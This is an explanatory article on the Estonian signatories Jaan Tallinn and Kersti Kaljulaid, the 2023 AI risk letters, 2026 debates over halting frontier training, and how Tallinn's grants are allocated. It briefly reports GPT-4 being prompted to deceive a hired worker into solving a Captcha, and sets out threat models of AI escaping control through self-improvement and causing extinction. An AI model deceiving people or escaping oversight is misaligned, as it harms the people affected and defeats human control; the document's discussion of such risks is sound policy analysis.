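# Jaan Tallinn and Kersti Kaljulaid: two Estonian signatories of the 2023 AI risk letters

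## The two open letters of 2023 and Kersti Kaljulaid's signature

Jaan Tallinn and Kersti Kaljulaid are Estonians who signed public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Tallinn, a programmer and investor, was a founding engineer of the internet calling service Skype. He later co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Kaljulaid was Estonia's first female president, serving from October 2016 to October 2021. She trained as a biologist, and before becoming president she advised a prime minister, ran a power plant and spent twelve years at the European Court of Auditors, which checks the European Union's spending.

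The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), hereafter the pause letter, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. About ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, hereafter the CAIS statement, a single sentence on the danger of extinction. Tallinn signed both, and Kaljulaid signed the CAIS statement. The list of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute attached to the pause letter in May 2023 includes Tallinn but not Kaljulaid, though it covers only a small fraction of the 27,565 people who had signed by then.

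### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Tallinn helped found the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

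The demand applied only to training new frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. This was narrower than the headlines suggested. Companies could keep selling what they had already released, and other AI research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the call concerned "a very small pool of actors".

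The signatories argued for a pause because AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks while companies raced to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and risk losing control of civilisation to nonhuman minds. They said that unelected technology executives should not settle such questions. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only when confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, with greater confidence required when the possible effects were larger. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that the point had arrived.

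During the six-month pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors were to check compliance. The protocols had to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high bar for software. Developers were also to work with policymakers on measures including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute cited research on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genetic material, as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments over safety fears, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for continuing the work.

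The letter gathered signatures quickly. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the Future of Life Institute eventually listed 31,810. The institute's staff wrote the text with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who also signed it. Most other signatories first saw the letter when they were asked to sign. Some names were false, because the letter leaked onto social media before its release and pranksters added people who had never agreed. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, so those names are more reliable than the total.

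### The CAIS statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety gave two purposes for the statement in a preamble longer than the statement itself. The first was to open up discussion, because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a very short text might help. The second was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously, so that people who worried in private would learn that others shared their concern.

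Dawn reported that more than 350 people had signed when the statement appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, were among them. Senior colleagues of all three also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, was first on the list. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. LeCun, who worked at Meta, did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointedly noted that Meta's leaders were absent, though one of the company's marketing directors did sign. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person.

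Kaljulaid is listed under "Other Notable Figures", the category for signatories who are not AI scientists. The organisers named her in their press release. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) names her, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben as big names from outside technology. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) lists her with the podcaster Sam Harris and the singer Grimes.

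Signatories of the pause letter endorsed a specific action, a pause by AI labs of at least six months, while signatories of the CAIS statement endorsed a view of how high a priority the risk of extinction from AI should be. DW observed that the statement left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do so. Signing it also did not require believing that extinction was likely, since even a small chance of so large a loss could justify the same priority.

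A person could therefore sign either text and reject the other. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and keep training larger models. Someone who feared that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful developer could also sign the CAIS statement. A reader worried about propaganda and lost jobs might support a pause while thinking extinction far-fetched, since the pause letter's main text does not use the word. Musk and Wozniak, the most famous names on the pause letter, had not signed the CAIS statement when it was published. Kaljulaid's signature on the CAIS statement is no evidence for or against her supporting a pause.

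### Objections and replies

Critics of both letters often complained that warnings about future systems draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The Future of Life Institute answered that the concerns "are not mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among the harms it wanted addressed, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly replied that governments and industry should confront the threat to human existence while they deal with misuse and misinformation. These replies show that a person can care about both, but they do less to address the worry that attention is limited, since the CAIS statement names no AI risk other than extinction.

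Others called the pause letter hype. In response, the Future of Life Institute admitted that AI as capable as people at almost any task might not arrive soon, or at all, but argued that the danger did not depend on that forecast. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model designed to find medicines could generate new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented that testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a hired worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out.

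Indrek Seppo, a data scientist at the University of Tartu, told European Focus that the pause was not technically feasible and that he had no faith anyone would work out in six months how to continue. Asked about regulation more generally, he pointed to the millions of privately owned graphics cards, the chips on which AI programs run, and wondered how a state could police a teenager's bedroom. He still thought that the law had to change, but that nobody yet knew how.

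The organisers had the stronger argument on enforcement. They proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power and pausing runs above some threshold. A run larger than GPT-4's took a data centre and a great deal of money, so a teenager with a graphics card would have fallen far below any such threshold. Seppo's doubt about the six months is harder to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the policies it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it presented the pause as a chance for rival companies to coordinate and for political will to build. It answered the fear that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. These two answers are in tension, because a pause long enough to finish the work would also give competitors longer to catch up.

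The CAIS statement drew the opposite criticism, that it asked for too little. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that the statement should be more specific about the feared harm. The preamble makes plain that the statement was deliberately brief, and this brevity probably explains how rival executives and their critics came to sign the same text. But Cristianini had identified its drawback, which is that readers learn that many experts are worried but not how AI might cause extinction.

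TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) gave a more suspicious reading, that many of those raising the alarm were also resisting rules that might hurt their businesses. DW noted that Altman had recently threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the draft AI Act, then partly backed down. This is a fair reason to distrust some signatories' politics, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and it applies poorly to the academics and former officials who signed.

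### What followed

No six-month pause took place. A year after the pause letter, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, with vast investments in computing. He was more positive about what governments had done. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre did not claim that the letter caused these steps, and he judged that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a stronger appeal with no fixed term, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely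 and the public strongly supports it. That statement has gathered 134,015 signatures.

### Kaljulaid on technology and the state

Kaljulaid is not known to have explained publicly why she signed the CAIS statement, but her views on technology and law are well documented from her presidency onward. The Estonian presidency carries no executive power, so she promoted digital government abroad while ministers ran it at home. Moore (2018), in *How Estonia Is Leading the Charge in E-Citizenship*, summed up her message as the claim that technology makes people free.

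She gave a longer account in 2018 at Chatham House, the foreign policy institute in London. In the transcript, *How Nations Can Cope with Digital Transformation*, she attributed Estonia's digital services to permissive law and a lack of money. Every resident could use one state-backed digital identity for both public and private services. Trust in the system depended on limits the state had placed on itself. An official who looked up a citizen's records without cause committed an offence, and Kaljulaid would be notified if the police checked her own tax file. Asked about China's social credit system, she said the technology would allow something similar anywhere, but that such limits prevented it in a liberal democracy.

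Kaljulaid thought that true artificial intelligence was probably further off than Musk believed. She recalled that when she was training in genetics, everyone had been sure that scientists would clone a dog by 2010 and human beings by 2020, and she said that none of this had happened. (A South Korean team had in fact cloned a dog in 2005.) So she took apocalyptic analyses "with a pinch of salt". She was still worried, though, and argued that a system could be devastating without thinking for itself. In her example, someone sends a self-learning computer worm into a nuclear facility to sabotage it. On a machine there that has recently been online, the worm finds a news report that the United Nations plans to ban military AI. The worm can act automatically on what it finds, and its makers can no longer predict what it will do.

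She also took up the thought experiment in which an AI turns the whole world into paperclips because someone gave it a bad goal. Sceptics reply that an intelligent system would never act on such a stupid instruction. Kaljulaid countered that people, who are intelligent by any definition, had put a lot of electricity and computing power into mining Bitcoin, a currency she considered unconnected to the real economy, even though they knew something would go wrong. She asked why an AI would behave better. The comparison shows that intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is.

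She favoured a legal remedy and said Estonia wanted to regulate the interaction between a person and an algorithm rather than particular technologies. A rule could, for example, forbid anyone to destroy the world, whatever tools they used. This would probably require a separate legal status covering both AI and automated systems that look like AI to most people, without lawmakers needing to tell the two apart. She also worried that multilateral bodies were taking much longer to regulate AI than engineers were taking to build it. Governments knew roughly who had nuclear weapons and had had seventy years to come to terms with them, whereas AI would probably come from outside government.

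Estonia did not pass the single law. According to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian body that advises governments on digital services, the government convened an expert group in 2018 and commissioned a legal study from Tallinn University of Technology. In 2019 the study recommended against one comprehensive AI act, because the issues were too varied and the technology too immature to regulate meaningfully. Estonia later took part in the EU negotiations that produced the AI Act in 2024.

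After leaving office in 2021, Kaljulaid set up a foundation whose subjects include the social effects of digitalisation. Since 2022 she has co-chaired the Global Tech Security Commission. According to GIWPS, an institute at Georgetown University, the commission aims to protect freedom from "technological authoritarianism". Kaljulaid (2026) also lists seats on a Microsoft advisory council on technology and national security and on the Multiverse AI Advisory Board in her curriculum vitae.

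She has criticised the industry despite these ties. Six months after the CAIS statement, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Kaljulaid (2023) wrote in *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* that Europe should not let a handful of technology firms hold its political process to ransom. The heads of several such firms had also signed the 22-word statement, which did not commit its signatories to any position on the Act.

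Kaljulaid returned to the balance of power between states and companies in *One-way, two-way or circular traffic*, an opinion piece for the University of Tartu. She calculated that in 2000 the US federal budget was about 78 times the turnover of Microsoft, then the largest listed company, and was in surplus. She put the comparable multiple for 2024 at 16, with a deficit of 6%. The fall is large, although the ratio is a rough guide to power because budget and turnover measure different things.

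Kaljulaid still wants the state to use more AI. In the e-Estonia interview *President Kersti Kaljulaid*, she praised a tool that Estonia's unemployment insurance fund uses to predict how likely a jobseeker is to find work and adjust its help accordingly. Asked about threats to democracy, she named social profiling, which uses AI to sort and target people. She said the danger grows when anyone can modify an open-source model without oversight. She approved of companies that decline to release their models fully, and named OpenAI as one.

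## Why Jaan Tallinn signed, and what he has asked for since

Tallinn had worried about advanced AI for about fourteen years when he signed the two letters of 2023. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so his signature on it is not evidence of support from outside the institute.

### From computer games to existential risk

Tallinn started out writing computer games in Estonia. He told Edge, an online magazine, that he earned about $5,000 in Swedish kronor while the rouble was collapsing, a fortune at the time, and then spent about a decade in games. He moved on to peer-to-peer software, which lets users' computers exchange data without a central server. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, credits him with co-founding the file-sharing service Kazaa and then using similar technology to help build Skype. By 2010 Tallinn was telling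 audiences that Skype would probably be the most successful project of his life, and that he had to work out what to do next.

He had already found a candidate in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist whose blog posts he read in 2009. The argument that persuaded him concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human input. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965. In a 2018 interview in San Francisco, Tallinn said he treated such arguments like code. He looked for a bug, and if he could not find one, he gave the argument some probability of being right. Kahn instead traces the worry to Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. Tallinn's account fits the dates better, since DeepMind did not exist until 2010.

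In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and in 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission put him on its expert group on AI in 2018, and the United Nations appointed him to its advisory body on AI in October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement.

### What he wanted from public warnings

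In the 2018 interview, Tallinn said he could lend his reputation for being practical, which he had earned through Skype, to arguments he believed but that people would not take seriously without a known figure behind them. His example was Price, who had heard the case for existential risk many times but began to take it seriously only when someone with a practical record in software did. Signing a public letter lends a reputation in much the same way, but to a larger audience.

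He also thought the range of acceptable opinion was too narrow. He said technological unemployment was the strangest AI topic people could discuss in respectable company. He wanted them to consider effects beyond society, including on the physical environment. The CAIS statement directly served the aim of widening the discussion, since its organisers hoped to make severe risks easier to talk about.

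The pause letter was closer to another of Tallinn's interests, cooperation between parties who do not trust each other. He mentioned satellites, which had made deforestation harder to hide, and blockchains, which let people agree on a record without a central authority. Rival companies would face the same kind of problem in verifying a pause, though neither tool would solve it alone.

In 2018, however, he was not asking for a halt. He was pleased with the growth in researchers and money, and his main regret was that the field was working "against an unknown deadline". He had also become less sure which disaster to expect, because newcomers kept bringing plausible new theories. Between 2018 and 2020 he gave Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 for work on faults in existing systems, such as bias and opaque decisions. At the time he saw such research as a way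 to prepare for superhuman AI, and he told Kahn that techniques for explaining what a medical system does "might make it much safer to deploy something that is smarter than us".

### The BBC interview of December 2026

He now seems less unsure of the deadline. On 5 December 2026 the BBC released a clip of an interview with him for *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, which aired the next day. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep control of AI. He did not think any government had realised what would happen if it did not act.

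This forecast is conditional, but some of the coverage left that out of the headline. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) gives the condition in its first sentence instead. The condition also varies between reports. In Dina's version, extinction follows if AI escapes human control, whereas in International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), it follows if governments fail to regulate. The second forecast is much bolder. Many people who doubt Tallinn's timetable would accept that AI beyond anyone's control could kill everyone. The second forecast also assumes that companies will build such systems within a few years and fail to control them on their own.

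Tallinn called for a temporary halt to training. Companies could keep using existing models while governments and researchers worked on better safeguards. Reports differ on whether he meant all new models or only frontier models. The narrower reading fits his reasons better, since a small model that does one routine job adds little to the danger he describes. Either way, he was asking for more than the pause letter's six months could have achieved, because he tied the halt to progress on safety.

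Tallinn said policymakers were becoming more aware of the risks, and he welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) notes that the same administration had generally supported AI development and regulated it lightly. But blocking a release is a weaker measure than the one he wants, because the company has already trained the model and may be able to use it internally. The accident Tallinn described in 2018 happens inside a laboratory, before any release.

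His remark about governments was harsh on Britain. Five days before the clip appeared, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office presented this as a principle that nations urgently needed to rally behind. Burnham had plainly noticed the danger, but he had not proposed to stop anyone from training AI systems.

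### The argument for a halt

Tallinn argues that companies increasingly use AI to build AI, that the resulting systems may escape human control, and that nobody can yet guarantee how they will behave. He therefore thinks companies should stop training more capable models, while people keep using the existing ones.

Tallinn told the BBC that AI capabilities were growing exponentially because AI was helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supports part of his account of AI's growth. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham quotes a letter from the institute. Its staff wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would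 go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement.

That uncertainty is the best objection to this step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes AI's part in AI research as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code or speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. So AI's current role in building AI does not show that a runaway process has begun. The objection weakens Tallinn's talk of exponential growth more than his case for acting early, because a halt that starts after a model can build its own successor may come too late.

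Tallinn originally feared an accident in which a system that learns how to learn starts improving itself, and its makers find that they can no longer turn it off. A sceptic can reply that today's systems are too opaque, even to themselves, to redesign themselves. Tallinn accepted in 2018 that this might be true, and said there would then be no immediate danger of a sudden takeoff in a laboratory. But he thought the world could still become unstable, because humans would no longer be the smartest planners on the planet. He called this scenario messier and less clearly defined, and gave it some probability too. It is harder to refute than the laboratory accident because it does not depend on one dramatic event, but for the same reason it offers little basis for a forecast measured in years.

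Tallinn also described how loss of control could lead to extinction. Humans survive only within a narrow range of physical conditions, and a temperature change of a hundred degrees, tiny on an astronomical scale, would kill everyone in minutes. An AI does not need those conditions, so he asked why it would preserve them. On this account, people could die even if the AI bore them no malice. The argument assumes, though, that the AI has the power to alter the planet and that its developers have failed to make it care about the people living there.

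Tallinn and Amodei disagree about whether developers can prevent that failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend on choices such as how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something seems wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

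The evidence so far favours Tallinn on the narrower point that nobody can give a guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Amodei's company, Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger's figure supports Tallinn's alarm more than his expectation of extinction, because it is compatible with survival being much more likely.

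Critics have again complained of hype, as they did about the pause letter, and some suspect that the largest developers want rules that protect their lead. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that analysts and former government evaluators thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Tallinn is open to the same suspicion because he was an early investor in Anthropic. A halt would stop Anthropic from training its next product, so calling for one is an unlikely way to promote the company. But a halt would also keep new rivals to today's leading models off the market while it lasted.

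### Can anyone stop?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The concern about authoritarian states is strongest as an argument against a halt by one country or company. It is weaker against an international halt that includes China, though someone would have to negotiate and verify such a halt.

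Tallinn had thought about how to bring China in. In 2018 he argued that countries would find it easier to discuss AI as a threat to the environment than as a social question, because everyone needs a habitable planet. The year before, he had helped to draw up the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI, and he thought the one on human rights could keep the Chinese from joining. He also suggested, half-jokingly, that China might act as the responsible adult because it took pride in long-term thinking. These ideas might help to open talks, but they give a government little assurance that its rival has actually stopped training.

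British ministers showed no interest in acting first. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, appeared on the same BBC programme as Tallinn and rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Reynolds also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, and said that much of the race was between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

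Reynolds has a point, because Britain mostly buys its frontier models from abroad, and if it alone banned training, the American companies would carry on at home. His argument works less well against rules on what companies may sell in Britain, and the Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set those terms. Neither man answers Tallinn, who was addressing governments in general, including those whose companies do the training. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, had come closer to Tallinn's concern that week when she called for testing before release to become the norm and said that keeping control of AI would require cooperation with China.

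### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that the company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on a discussion forum.

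A reader on the forum asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which should make a deception harder to hide.

Even a sincere delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small largely because the company's other research continues. Amodei can still be right that the pause sets the company back, since six weeks may matter a great deal to its place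 in the race even if they hardly change when the race reaches a dangerous point.

Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period during which developers may not use a new, more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. If developers kept to that throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, according to the group's model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between measures is more useful than the exact figures.

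Anthropic's delay differs from Tallinn's demand in length, and it also binds only one company and covers only pretraining. After pretraining, companies improve models further through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded when it succeeds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued days later that the industry should not rely on a cap on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He wrote that such a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. His argument was about caps, but a long stop to pretraining alone could create the same incentive, whereas the halt to all training that Tallinn appears to want would not.

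Lifland is much nearer to Tallinn than to Amodei. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His pause would cover research as well as training. Tallinn would let people keep using existing models, and his proposal, as reported, doesn't specify whether companies could use them to prepare better successors for when the halt ends.

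## How Tallinn's grants are decided and where they go

Tallinn gives away tens of millions of dollars a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises most of his published grant rounds by recruiting evaluators and converting their judgements into grant amounts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland's estimates, was the largest recipient in the 2025 grant round that Tallinn paid for. Its support for a pause is therefore weaker evidence for his view than support from a group he does not fund, although he may have backed people who already agreed with him.

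### The pledge of 2020 to 2024

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to five years of giving, ending in 2024. For 2024 he had to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. That price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million in endpoint grants, his term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work. He spent another $2.0 million on overhead and software for philanthropy.

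The value of a pledge in ether rises and falls with the market. If the year's lowest price had been $1,000, the same formula would have required $20 million, and at $4,000, $80 million. This suits a donor with cryptocurrency to give, because he owes more when his holdings are worth more, and using the lowest price keeps the commitment conservative. It suits recipients less well, since their rents and salaries do not fall when ether does. The formula set only a minimum, so Tallinn could give more in a bad year, but he has named crypto prices and the difficulty of turning assets into cash as limits on his grants.

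The five-year pledge ended with 2024. Tallinn said he would keep giving, and he pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 grant round. He had already made over $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of that year. When a reader asked whether he had an end game for his philanthropy, given how soon he expected advanced AI, Tallinn (2025) replied that he had no plan. He said that his timelines were uncertain and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on".

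The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) records cover only part of Tallinn's giving. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $19.86 million for the fund's main 2024 round and $4.1 million for a smaller round on computer hardware. The two rounds total a little under half of the $51 million, which is consistent with Tallinn's remark that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's list.

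### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators called Recommenders read the applications, and each gives every applicant they assess a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. The Recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.

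The Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn, as the funder, draws similar curves for the Recommenders to show how useful it would be to let each of them direct the next dollar. An algorithm uses both sets of curves to hand out the money in turns. At each turn, one Recommender's next portion goes to the applicant he or she values most at that point. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

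In an invented example, Ann and Ben have $60,000 to divide among a laboratory, a school and a campaign. The table shows how much good they think each dollar would do in the first, second and third $10,000 an applicant receives from any source.

| Applicant | Ann's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 6, 3 |
| School | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Campaign | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 6 |

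The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns directing $10,000 at a time. Ann starts with the laboratory. Ben would have chosen it too, but he values a second portion there at only 6, so he funds the campaign. Ann gives the laboratory its second portion, and Ben gives the campaign another. Ann values a first portion for the school at 7 and a third for the laboratory at 6, so she funds the school next. Ben gives his last portion to the campaign. The campaign ends up with $30,000, the laboratory with $20,000 and the school with $10,000.

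The campaign gets the most money even though Ann thinks it is worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this, and says in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that the system generally favours "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". That year, a recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, stood even though two or more Recommenders publicly disowned it. The system helps unusual projects that a committee might reject, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast direct a lot of money.

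SFF partly offsets this with a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves. If the funder in the example had used only that average, the laboratory would have received $30,000 and the campaign $20,000. The split also depends on how much the funder trusts each evaluator. If the funder deferred more to Ann, she would direct more of the portions and the campaign would get less.

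Funders can still game the method to some extent. If Ben had gone first, he would have paid for the laboratory, so he could gain by pretending to like it less and letting Ann pay. The discussions make this harder to hide, and a funder who noticed could defer to Ben less.

### Speculation grants and matching pledges

A grant round takes about six to eight months, which is too slow for some applicants, so Tallinn also funds speculation grants, which one person can approve in as little as a week. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people, called Speculators, could approve these grants in February 2025. They had a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began.

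The Recommenders in the next round judge each speculation grant afterwards, and SFF adjusts the Speculator's budget to match. In SFF's own example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000, which leaves her with $150,000. The Recommenders decide that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much good as the round's most valuable dollar. Tallinn has set the total for these adjustments at three times the combined value the Recommenders assign to the grants, so SFF adds $99,000 to Alice's budget, bringing it to $249,000. She never owns the money and can only recommend how to spend it.

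SFF subtracts a speculation grant from the amount a funding round later recommends, but recipients keep any excess. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, had been awarded $433,911 in speculation funding before the 2025 round recommended $289,000. It kept the larger sum and got nothing more from the round. The round also recommended $772,000 for the separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund, including $285,000 awarded earlier. The two organisations were due about $1.2 million in all.

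Speculators also largely decide which applications are considered in a round. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can admit other applications but rarely do.

In 2025, SFF added matching pledges, which are grants that Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money from other donors. Tallinn described the scheme as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". Applicants choose how much he pays for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose the lowest rate for its pledge of $696,000, so it must raise nearly $2.8 million elsewhere to collect the full amount.

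Applicants can decline matching, but those who accept it get an advantage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains the calculation. The algorithm first works out the grants without matching. It then divides the expected value of an applicant's funding with the outside donations by its value without them, multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by the result, and runs the allocation again.

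If this multiplier is 1.5 for the school in the invented example, Ann's values for the school become 10.5, 7.5 and 4.5, so she funds it first. That leaves Ben to pay for the laboratory's first portion, and each of the three applicants receives $20,000. The school has gained $10,000 at the campaign's expense, though neither Recommender has changed their mind about either applicant.

The advantage may be larger than the matching scheme warrants, because SFF accepts donations that would have arrived anyway. It excludes Tallinn's own money from the match, but includes donations that were already planned and donations from people who had never heard of the pledge. Matching also favours organisations with an established base of supporters over new ones, which may have nobody else to ask.

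### The 2025 round

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve Recommenders in three tracks. SFF had introduced the tracks the year before, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Six Recommenders sat on the Main Track, which has the broadest remit. Three sat on the Freedom Track, which focuses on ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and three sat on the Fairness Track, which focuses on ways to use AI to give power to people who lack it. Applicants can flag a proposal for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but Recommenders on every track may fund any eligible application.

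SFF expected the round to distribute $10 million to $20 million, but the recommendations totaled $34.33 million. The expected payout was slightly higher, at $34.92 million, because some speculation grants exceeded the later recommendations. SFF often exceeds its estimates. For example, its first round of 2023 distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. About a quarter of the 2025 total, $8.83 million, was matching pledges that recipients still had to earn.

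| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six Recommenders) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three Recommenders) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (three Recommenders) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million |
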